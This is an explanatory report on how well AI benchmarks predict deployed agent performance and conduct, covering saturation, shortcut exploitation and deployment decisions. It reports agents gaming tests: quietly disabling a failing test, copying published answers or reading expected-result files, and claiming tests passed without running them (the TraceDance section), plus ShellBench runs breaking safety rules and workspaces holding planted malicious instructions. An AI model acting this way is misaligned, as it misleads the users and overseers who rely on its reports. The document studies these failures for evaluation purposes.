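| Fixing automated build checks | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing reported bugs | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described bugs | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing new programs | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

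GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of work. The gap between benchmark scores and user ratings was widest for writing new programs, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher but users rated it 18% lower.

The correlations are much less certain than these preferences. Across the seven types of work, changes in ratings and in benchmark scores correlated at 0.66 for the two Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.11 in their text and −0.18 in their table, but recalculating it from the table's seven rows gives about +0.30. With only seven points, a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, and a correlation of −0.11 with one from about −0.8 to 0.7. The data therefore don't show that benchmarks track ratings better for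 one pair of models than for the other.

Some of the ratings in the table are also imprecise. Each type of work had at least 35 ratings. If both models had 35 and ratings typically vary by about 1.2 stars, the difference between their averages has a margin of error of more than half a star, or about 14% of the average rating. Most of the rating differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are smaller than that.

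User ratings also differ from task success. Users gave slightly higher ratings when the agent's code went into their project, but the correlation was only about 0.1. They may rate an agent highly because it explains itself well or replies quickly, or because they haven't yet noticed that it quietly disabled a failing test.

### Predicting people's ratings from ordinary tests

Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that ordinary benchmarks can predict what people like, in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*. They compared four Llama 2 chat models on 160 standard tests, including MMLU and ARC, and had more than 2,000 people judge the models' replies in thousands of conversations. Scores on most of the tests correlated strongly with people's judgements, and a regression on the scores predicted those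 judgements accurately.

But the four models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so almost any two measures that improve with size will rank them in the same order. Two unrelated measures would agree on the order by chance one time in 24. A buyer comparing models from several companies can't rely on such a simple order, as the preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 illustrates.

Even within this family, conduct was an exception, with a few of the human evaluations, including those of safety and of dishonesty under adversarial questioning, correlating negatively with the standard tests. People generally liked the larger models more, but those models did worse when people tried to draw out bad behaviour. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the audit of knowledge scores also found a contrast between task success and conduct.

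### Whether agent tests rank agents reliably

Choosing an agent by its results on agent tasks instead of its multiple-choice scores would help a shop only if agents that do well on the tested tasks also do well on new ones.

An industrial competition in 2025 provides a rare direct check on whether agents' scores on public tasks predict their results on hidden ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered to build agents that help maintain equipment such as industrial chillers. Teams could see their scores on 11 public tasks while building their agents. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about kinds of equipment that had not appeared before. One track tested how well the agent planned, and the other how well it carried out a given plan.

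| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the public ranking predicted the hidden one fairly well, although scores fell by 11 points on average. Part of that fall may be due to luck, because the organisers chose each team's best public result, and best results are often lucky. In execution, the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The team that ranked first publicly fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

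These swings look smaller when counted in tasks. On 11 tasks, 72.7% is eight successes, 63.6% is seven and 45.5% is five. The 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. Suppose the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 8 points, and luck on 11 tasks added variation with a standard deviation of 15 points. Public and hidden scores would then correlate at only about 0.22, even if every team were as good on the new tasks as on the old.

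In the position paper *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) return to the competition. They give a 95% interval of about −0.64 to +0.45 for the execution correlation and call the result only suggestive. They argue that the makers of agent benchmarks should report predictive validity, which is how well a ranking on one set of tasks forecasts the ranking on another. The second set could be more tasks of the same kind, tasks about different equipment, or the same tasks in different words. They concede that the existing evidence is too limited to confirm their view that current rankings mostly lack predictive validity.

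Every team in the competition had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the results are about prompts and workflows. They don't show whether a public test would pick the better of two models. They are most relevant to a shop that has already chosen its model and wants to compare several versions of its instructions, which would take far more than eleven test conversations.

### Shortcuts in agent tests

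Agent tests have another weakness that multiple-choice tests mostly lack. An agent may use its tools to find the answer instead of doing the work. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for this in the records of 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks. They counted a score as misleading only if the test left a shortcut open, the agent used it, and the result received credit. An agent that opens a file with the answers but doesn't use them has not inflated its score.

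They measure the effect by comparing scores on the same task with and without the shortcut:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

If a refund test left the expected final state of the database in a file the agent could read, an agent might complete 90% of the tasks with the file and 40% without it. *G* would be 0.5, and more than half of the published score would come from the file.

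In one case, an agent had to find an efficient way to sort 16 numbers or a similar fixed-size list. The task description pointed to a best solution that was already public, and the agent received full marks for copying it instead of searching for its own. Shao and colleagues found such problems in 67.0% of the runs on one science benchmark and 66.7% of the tasks on another, AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the shortcut had raised scores by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

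Those two benchmarks are the worst examples the researchers highlight, so the percentages don't describe agent tests in general. The comparisons also cover cases where the shortcut mattered. A language model first judged each run, but the researchers checked its evidence against the logs.

Copying a public solution during a test is a form of contamination, because the agent looks up an answer that an ordinary model would have had to memorise. This may not be misconduct, since a sensible engineer might also look up a known solution. Either way, the score overstates how well the agent will do on problems that have no published solution.

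### Everyday tasks from usage records

Some recent tests are built from records of what people ask agents to do. *ShellBench*, released in November 2026, has 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports results from 53,100 runs of 12 models in five harnesses. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), by the benchmark's makers, describes a typical task as a request of about 43 words and a workspace of about 188 files, such as emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Some of the files are out of date, contradict one another or contain malicious instructions.

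GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, as in the study of coding agents. The harnesses' average results ranged only from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw. The OpenClaw Foundation helped create the benchmark, though its harness led by only a small margin.

Many failures had little to do with knowledge. One task asked the agent to choose a restaurant for a group dinner. The agent picked the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but met every requirement in only 152. In 331 attempts, it failed only by not naming the files that supported its choice. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of all failures involved missing information, and that the agent had already collected that information in 87% of those cases.

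A user who only wanted a restaurant might not have minded the missing supporting files, but someone who asks an agent to approve payments probably would, because nobody can check its decision without them. The 62.5% pass rate depends heavily on how strict the requirements are, so a shop should read them before comparing that figure with its own needs.

GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% in all three. If it had the same 62.5% chance of success on every task, those figures would be about 95% and 24%. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and a shop could find many of them in advance by testing the kinds of request it receives. About a quarter of the tasks still had mixed results, although Koc notes that some of this variation may come from the automated judge.

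*ShellBench* also measures conduct, and 381 of its 721 marking criteria are about safety. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that of the 26,151 runs that met the correctness requirements, 2,589 (about one in ten) failed on safety. In those runs, the agent did something unsafe, such as recommending a payment it should have questioned.

### Tests of conduct from deployment

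*TraceDance* builds tests of conduct from occasions on which a deployed agent behaved badly. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, started with 252,557 sessions from two agent harnesses, one for coding and one for general office and personal tasks. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour, for example claiming that tests passed without running them. The system then works as follows:

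1. A program searches the sessions for moments where the behaviour may have occurred.
2. A language model confirms which of them are real examples.
3. The system cuts each session off just before the agent misbehaved.
4. Another model receives the session up to that point and produces the next step.
5. Three language models grade this step from 0 to 5, and it passes with an average of at least 4.

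The researchers built 107 such tests with 4,125 cases and ran nine models on them. The models passed 26.7% on average. Their pass rate was 67.9% for producing valid tool calls but only 8.1% for cases where they had to check something before continuing. After a background job failed, they read the error log first in only 0.6% of the cases that called for it. A refund agent that issues a refund before verifying the customer would be making the same kind of mistake.

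Every test case comes from a situation in which some agent had already gone wrong, so the tests contain only difficult moments and don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Most of the sessions came from agents built on ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 family of models, and situations in which those models fail may be easier or harder for others. Two human annotators both confirmed the misbehaviour in 84 of 100 sampled cases. For those cases, the automated grade agreed with the human one 81% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

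Min and colleagues argue from these results that models that do better at tasks don't always behave better. GPT-5.6 Sol has higher published scores than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but a lower pass rate on their tests. However, a response can also fail these tests by handling the situation poorly in some way other than the unwanted behaviour. The researchers report the share of failures that did show the unwanted behaviour, so readers can estimate how often each model misbehaved.

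| Model | Passed | Failures that showed the unwanted behaviour | All responses that showed it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 32.7% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 38.5% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 39.2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.2% | 29.8% | 22% |
| Kimi-K3 | 23.3% | 46.8% | 36% |

By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol is level with Claude Opus 4.8 and better than the two models that beat it on the pass rate, so the apparent conflict with its coding scores largely disappears. Success and good conduct can seem related or unrelated depending on whether a test penalises only bad behaviour or every inadequate response.

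Even an accurate overall ranking would hide differences that matter in a particular role. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall pass rate, but when an error message contained the fix, Kimi-K3 applied it in 57.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 27.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol was best at claiming that tests had passed only when it had evidence. A shop mainly worried about false statements to customers would care more about that result than about the overall pass rate.

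### Multiple-choice scores and incidents in deployment

None of these studies relates multiple-choice scores to how often the models cause incidents or fail in deployment. The Oxford trial compares exam scores with results for real people, but it tested three models and used invented illnesses. The study of coding agents involves real work and random assignment, but it uses agent benchmarks and ratings. *ShellBench* and *TraceDance* take their material from deployment but test models outside deployment.

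A company with many customers could run the missing study by randomly assigning conversations to agents built on different models, with the same instructions and harness, and counting the incidents. It would need many models, and about 23,500 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that causes one incident per 1,000 conversations from one that causes two.

Ordinary incident records can't replace such an experiment. Companies tend to give their most capable models the hardest and riskiest work, so those models could have more incidents per conversation even if they were safer at any given job. Customers and staff also report only the incidents they notice, and a capable agent's mistakes may be harder to spot.

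## What saturation does to the tests

A test is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the top that their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. Developers usually respond by reporting results on other tests. Multiple-choice scores for the best models of 2026 are therefore hard to find, which makes it hard to compare those scores with incidents.

### Where the scores stand

The three tests were close to their ceilings years ago. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, 95.3% on HellaSwag and 96.3% on ARC's Challenge Set. GPT-4 had almost matched people on HellaSwag, so that test could show little further improvement. By mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all scored about 88% on MMLU, just below the test makers' estimate of expert accuracy.

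Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists results on 14 benchmarks. The list omits MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, as well as the harder MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Most of the 14 test the model as an agent that writes code, operates a computer or does office work. The only general exam on the list is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice. The model scored 74.2% on it with tools.

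The successors to MMLU have not lasted long either. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records when each test left the company's index of general capability:

- MMLU-Pro in January 2026
- GPQA Diamond in September 2026
- the original Humanity's Last Exam in October 2026, replaced by HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions

When MMLU-Pro was dropped from the index, VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited it in their marketing. None of the nine tests now in the index is multiple-choice. Agent tests have been replaced just as fast. The telecom part of τ²-bench joined the index in September 2025. A banking test replaced it in June 2026 and lasted three months.

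Artificial Analysis (2026) called GPQA Diamond "exceptional" but saturated when it removed the test. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on it in 2023. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's newest model in June 2026 scored 94% and that Anthropic also considers the test saturated.

Even a high benchmark score depends on which models answer the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the evaluator Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards make it refuse many questions in sensitive fields. Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the two together scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. Counting the refusals as wrong answers lowered the score to 55.56%. A company whose agent handles laboratory supplies would care far more about that drop than about a difference of a point or two between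 leading models.

HLE-Diamond still separates some of the leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. On 1,000 questions, Fable's eight-point lead is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The 0.9-point gap between second and third is less than half a standard error and could easily be chance.

Saturation can also leave a developer short of evidence about its own models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, so the company judged the model's capability mainly from a survey of 16 staff.

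### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, they say the benchmark has *stagnated*.

MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is saturated. The five best models in the study's data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace the questions so that models cannot have memorised them, appears to have stagnated. Its top five models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of one another.

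Stagnation may come from a weakness that current models share. If a new training method removes that weakness, the stagnation can end, and the test will separate models that have the new training from those that don't. Stagnation can also come from noisy scoring or flawed questions. A team that sees several models stuck at 79% on a relevant test has reason to check again in six months. At 99%, better models would have almost no room to show an improvement.

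The definition of saturation does not depend on human performance. A test remains useful for comparing models that score above the human average if their scores still differ clearly.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the leaders cluster by comparing the gap between the first and fifth model with the uncertainty in their scores. With *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> as the two scores and *n* as the number of questions, the index is

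$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}$$

*S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when the gap is large. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high.

This formula divides by the square root of *n* instead of by *n*, as the ordinary formula for the standard error does, which makes a benchmark's size matter less. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the ordinary formula the largest ones would almost never look saturated.

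Suppose the best model scores 93% on MMLU and the fifth best 91%. These scores are invented, but 14,042 is the number of questions that evaluators normally score. The square root of 14,042 is about 118.5, so

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{0.0651 + 0.0819}{118.5}} \approx 0.035, \qquad R = \frac{0.02}{0.035} \approx 0.57, \qquad S = e^{-0.32} \approx 0.72$$

The index classifies this test as "high saturation". If we divide by all 14,042 questions instead, the standard error falls to about 0.32 points. The same gap is then 6.2 standard errors, and *S* is practically zero.

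In general, using the full number of questions multiplies *R* by the fourth root of *n*. The table covers five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail, and its last column is recalculated with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | *R* | *S* | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
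| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

The first and fifth models' scores on LiveBench and MATH-500 differ by less than about two standard errors, the usual threshold for telling models apart. The gap exceeds that threshold on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, even though the benchmark is highly saturated according to the index. With the discounted size, the gap falls short of two standard errors on every benchmark in the table, including Humanity's Last Exam, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as still discriminating well. The index is therefore best read as a measure of how bunched the top scores are, not as a test of whether the models differ.

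Using the full size would create a different problem. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, luck alone would separate the first from the fifth by about 1.6 standard errors on average, because they are the extremes of the group. The index would then be about 0.07, which counts as low saturation, even though the models did not differ.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the saturation index depends on how it is calculated. When they used the full size of each benchmark, the benchmarks kept much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. When they compared the first-ranked model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% stayed in the same category. Most benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one. The index is a reasonable guide to which of two tests is more saturated, but it is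 much less reliable for deciding whether a given test has passed a particular threshold.

It also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best model's score as the ceiling. LiveBench gets a higher value than MATH-500, even though the best models still miss about a fifth of the points on LiveBench.

### What the saturated tests have in common

To find out which tests saturate, Akhtar and colleagues collected 60 text benchmarks, most of them from reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The set includes MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HellaSwag and the ARC-AGI puzzles, but not ARC. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known faults, and the scores of the five models that did best on it.

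On their index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Some of the others have probably become highly saturated since. The top GPQA Diamond score in the data is 87.7%, but Anthropic reported 94% in 2026.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, a modest difference that is not statistically significant. In a regression on all the recorded properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Citations added little once age was included, so heavily cited benchmarks do not seem to saturate faster than less cited ones of the same age.

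Part of the effect of test size comes from how the index is calculated. Scores of 93% and 91% give *S* = 0.94 on a test with 500 questions and 0.72 on one with 14,042. More questions make real differences easier to detect, which is a good reason to write longer tests. But longer tests would tend to have lower saturation even if they were no better at spreading out models' scores.

Two popular remedies for saturation, private answers and open-ended questions, showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with private answers were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, far too few to show that secrecy is useless. The evidence on format is stronger, because the study compared 28 tests with fixed options and 31 with open-ended answers, of similar age, and found no meaningful difference in saturation.

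These results are consistent with the case for private tests and for removing the answer options. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40% in September 2026 to stop developers from gaming the results. A private test can do that and still saturate, because models may become good at it. Removing the options prevents a model from answering by elimination, but it doesn't stop the best models' scores from converging.

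Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. Forty of the benchmarks had documented faults, such as contamination or wrong answers. These were more saturated than the rest, but also about 20 months older on average. Older tests have had more time to saturate, and critics have had more time to document their faults, so the study can't show whether the faults contributed to saturation.

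### Whether a gap is real and whether it matters

A shop that sees one model score 93% on MMLU and another score 91% should ask whether the difference would hold up on more questions of the same kind, and whether it predicts how well the models handle refunds. Saturation makes it easy to confuse these two questions.

On the full test, the gap is 281 questions and is very unlikely to be luck. The calculation above understates the evidence because it treats the scores as if each model had answered its own random set of questions, when both answered the same ones. If exactly one of the two models is right on 6% of the questions, the standard error drops from 0.32 to about 0.21 points, and the gap is nearly ten standard errors.

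That only accounts for luck in the choice of questions. A different prompt or scoring method can also move a score by several points, and a longer test doesn't reduce these effects. If the two scores come from two developers' own reports, the discounted standard error of 3.5 points may be closer to the real uncertainty, although Akhtar and colleagues did not choose it for that reason.

Suppose the gap is real. How much it should influence the shop's choice depends on how closely MMLU tracks success at agent tasks. Let *b* be the average gain in agent success for each extra MMLU point, *Δ* the gap between the two models, and *σ* the spread in agent success among models with equal MMLU scores. If that spread follows a normal distribution, the chance that the model with the higher score is the better agent is

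$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{b\,\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The earlier illustration of range restriction assumed a correlation of 0.8 across all models. With the spreads used there, *b* is 1 and *σ* is 12 points. A lead of 2 points on MMLU then gives a 55% chance of having picked the better agent, barely more than a coin toss. A lead of 40 points gives 99%.

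Adding questions to MMLU would make the estimate of the two-point gap more precise but would not change the 55%. Only a test more closely related to the work would raise that figure. For conduct, the studies that compared models found no reliable positive relationship to put into the formula.

A small test can fail to detect a real difference between models. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a lead of 94% to 91% is six questions, or about 1.1 standard errors. That lead could be luck, but the models might still differ considerably in their knowledge of science.

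### Answer keys with mistakes in them

A perfect test-taker can't score 100% if some of the marked answers are wrong, as the audit found for MMLU. Let *w* be the share with a wrong key, *a* a model's accuracy on the other questions, and *g* how often it happens to choose the wrongly marked answer. Its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,a + w\,g$$

If *w* is 4%, a model that always gives the true answer scores 96%. A score of 93% is then three points below the ceiling instead of seven. A model that scores above 96% must have matched some of the wrong answers in the answer key.

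Mistakes in the answer key can also put the weaker model first. Suppose model A gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and gives the key's wrong answer on 10% of the miskeyed ones. Model B gets 94% of the correctly keyed questions right but gives the key's wrong answer on 60% of the miskeyed ones, perhaps because it memorised the answers from a website.

| | Correctly keyed questions | Wrongly keyed questions | Published score |
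|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 10% | 91.6% |
| Model B | 94% | 60% | 92.6% |

Model B leads by one point because more of its answers match the test's errors. The gap is statistically significant, since one point on 14,042 questions is more than three standard errors. The same errors would hardly matter in a comparison between models scoring 90% and 50%, because only 4% of the questions are bad and they can shift a score by at most 4 points.

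Harder tests can also have wrong answers in their answer keys, since fewer people can check them. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding. Agent tests can have grading errors too. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

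### Saturation as mastery

Saturation may be good news. If all the children in a class get full marks on a spelling test, they have learned to spell the words, and it doesn't matter that the test failed to rank them. Akhtar and colleagues accept that if a test is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, convergence near its ceiling may mean that the models have mastered that skill.

A high score is evidence of ability only to the extent that the test is valid. That evidence is weak for HellaSwag, where models make most of the same choices without seeing the scene, so a score of 95% doesn't establish that they understand what usually happens next. It is stronger for ARC, whose questions come from real school exams. A model that gets 96% of them right with all the options in view very probably knows most of primary-school and lower-secondary science. MMLU falls in between, since most of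 its questions are sound but models get some answers right by recognising the correct option.

If every candidate model has mastered the material a benchmark covers, a user can stop comparing them on it. When an agent built on one of them fails, ignorance of that material is also an unlikely explanation.

A model can master a test and still be unreliable at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, written in groups of four related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated tries and related prompts.

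Much of that fall is what you would expect from repeating the test, since four independent tries that each succeed 96% to 98% of the time will all succeed in 85% to 92% of cases. The models were not much more erratic than their single-try scores implied, but small error rates still add up in a shop. An agent that handles 97% of refunds correctly will get about 30 wrong in 1,000. The prompts were also chosen so that a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image, so the rates may not carry over to written requests, though they would be more relevant if the shop asked customers for photographs.

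A model can also top a broad index and still be unable to do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

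## What test scores can contribute to a decision to deploy

A company must decide whether to deploy a model before it knows how the model will behave with the company's users. Some developers publish the reasons for their decisions, and several governments have issued advice on testing, so outsiders can check how much weight multiple-choice scores get.

### Multiple-choice tests in developers' decisions

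Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the tests it ran and the decisions it based on them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has sections under "capabilities" on GMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU; MILU, a test in Indian languages; and Humanity's Last Exam. It has no section on MMLU itself, HellaSwag or ARC. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, appears among the safety results.

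Anthropic uses only one multiple-choice test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), to assess the risk from biological and chemical weapons. It considers the test together with longer agent tasks and exercises with human experts.

Anthropic assessed the conduct of Mythos 5.1 through an automated audit of its behaviour, attempts to trick it with hidden instructions, and monitoring of its use inside the company. The model beat its predecessor, Mythos 5, on most capability tests, but those higher scores would not have revealed two problems with its conduct. It did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and it handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

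OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similarly treated a high score on an automated test as a reason to investigate further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used automated tests as a first sign that a model might have crossed a danger threshold, and slower "deep dives" to check. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year relied on "early warning evaluations" to alert the company before a model reached a dangerous level of capability.

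### Official guidance

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance about automated benchmarks, written for developers, outside evaluators and companies that deploy AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. NIST also asked when benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed the agency to research on how reliably agents work.

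Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on a test's questions from its likely accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. It uses results for 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and a short version of Global-MMLU. This can help a buyer judge how far to trust a score as a measure of exam performance, but not whether the model will issue refunds correctly.

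NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published a best-practice document on automated tests. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results or the special problems of testing agents. A shop that followed it carefully could get a sound score but would still have to work out what the score means for its refund agent.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists question-and-answer sets among its methods for evaluating serious risks. It also lists deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave and studies of how much a model helps people.

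In August 2026, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework uses multiple-choice scores.

### Ruling a model out

A knowledge test is most useful when a model fails it, because a model that lacks the knowledge a job requires cannot do the job. A model that has the knowledge may still fail for other reasons, such as poor tool use or an inability to recover from errors.

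Suppose a shop has 100 candidate models, and 60 of them could handle its refunds. Of those 60, 95% pass a knowledge test, and so do half of the other 40. The table compares this test with a saturated one, which every candidate passes.

| | Fail the test | Unable, among those that fail | Pass the test | Unable, among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that some models fail | 23 | 87% | 77 | 26% |
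| Saturated test | 0 | none fail | 100 | 40% |

The first test removes half of the unsuitable models, along with three good ones. Choosing only from the models that pass lowers the risk of picking an unsuitable one from 40% to 26%, which is useful but far from proof that the chosen model is suitable. The saturated test removes no models and leaves the risk at 40%. Raising its pass mark from 85% to 92% would exclude some models, but a difference of a few points near the ceiling is weak evidence of which ones can do the work.

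A low score is a good reason to rule out a model only if the agent needs the knowledge the test covers, the harness cannot supply it, and the model did not fail merely by ignoring the answer format.

A low score on a good virology test is reassuring, because a model that knows very little virology is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon. But a model can also score low by refusing to answer. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores on its automated tests of whether a model can help with known weapons, so it took several scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse.

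### What a pass says about conduct

For conduct, a knowledge test may not even be useful for ruling models out. Suppose that 20% of the candidates have unacceptable conduct, for example because they lie to customers about failed refunds. Bayes' rule gives the risk that remains after a candidate passes a test:

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad}) + P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}$$

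If 95% of good and bad candidates alike pass a knowledge test, the risk that a candidate who passes is bad is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.76), or 20%, the same as before the test. Now suppose the shop runs a trial in the role, with difficult customers and a payment system that sometimes fails. If 90% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones pass, the risk after a pass falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.72), or about 8%.

| Out of 100 candidates | Good ones left | Bad ones left | Risk that a remaining candidate is bad |
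|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Knowledge test | 76 | 19 | 20% |
| Trial in the role | 72 | 6 | 8% |

How much evidence a pass provides that a candidate is good depends only on the ratio between the pass rates of good and bad candidates. A harder or longer knowledge test would not help if both groups still passed equally often. Equal pass rates are an assumption, but the audit that compared knowledge scores with conduct found no reliable relationship between them, and nearly all leading models would pass MMLU at any reasonable pass mark.

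To bring the risk down to 1% while still passing 90% of good candidates, the trial could pass no more than about 3.6% of bad ones. A second trial with the same pass rates would reduce the risk from 8% to about 3%, but only if it were independent of the first. If both used the same kind of simulated customer, a bad candidate that passed the first trial would probably pass the second.

### High scores in virology

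The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety made VCT, a multiple-choice virology test that includes images. Experts who took it averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that average as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, Claude Opus 5 55% and Mythos 5 59%. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores from 40% to 57% for the models it compares. All of these models scored far above the experts' average, so developers can no longer point to a low score on this test as reassurance.

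Anthropic uses two danger thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic concluded from VCT and its other evaluations that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" CB-1. It was not fully confident that the model had crossed the threshold, but treated it as if it had, adding filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass them.

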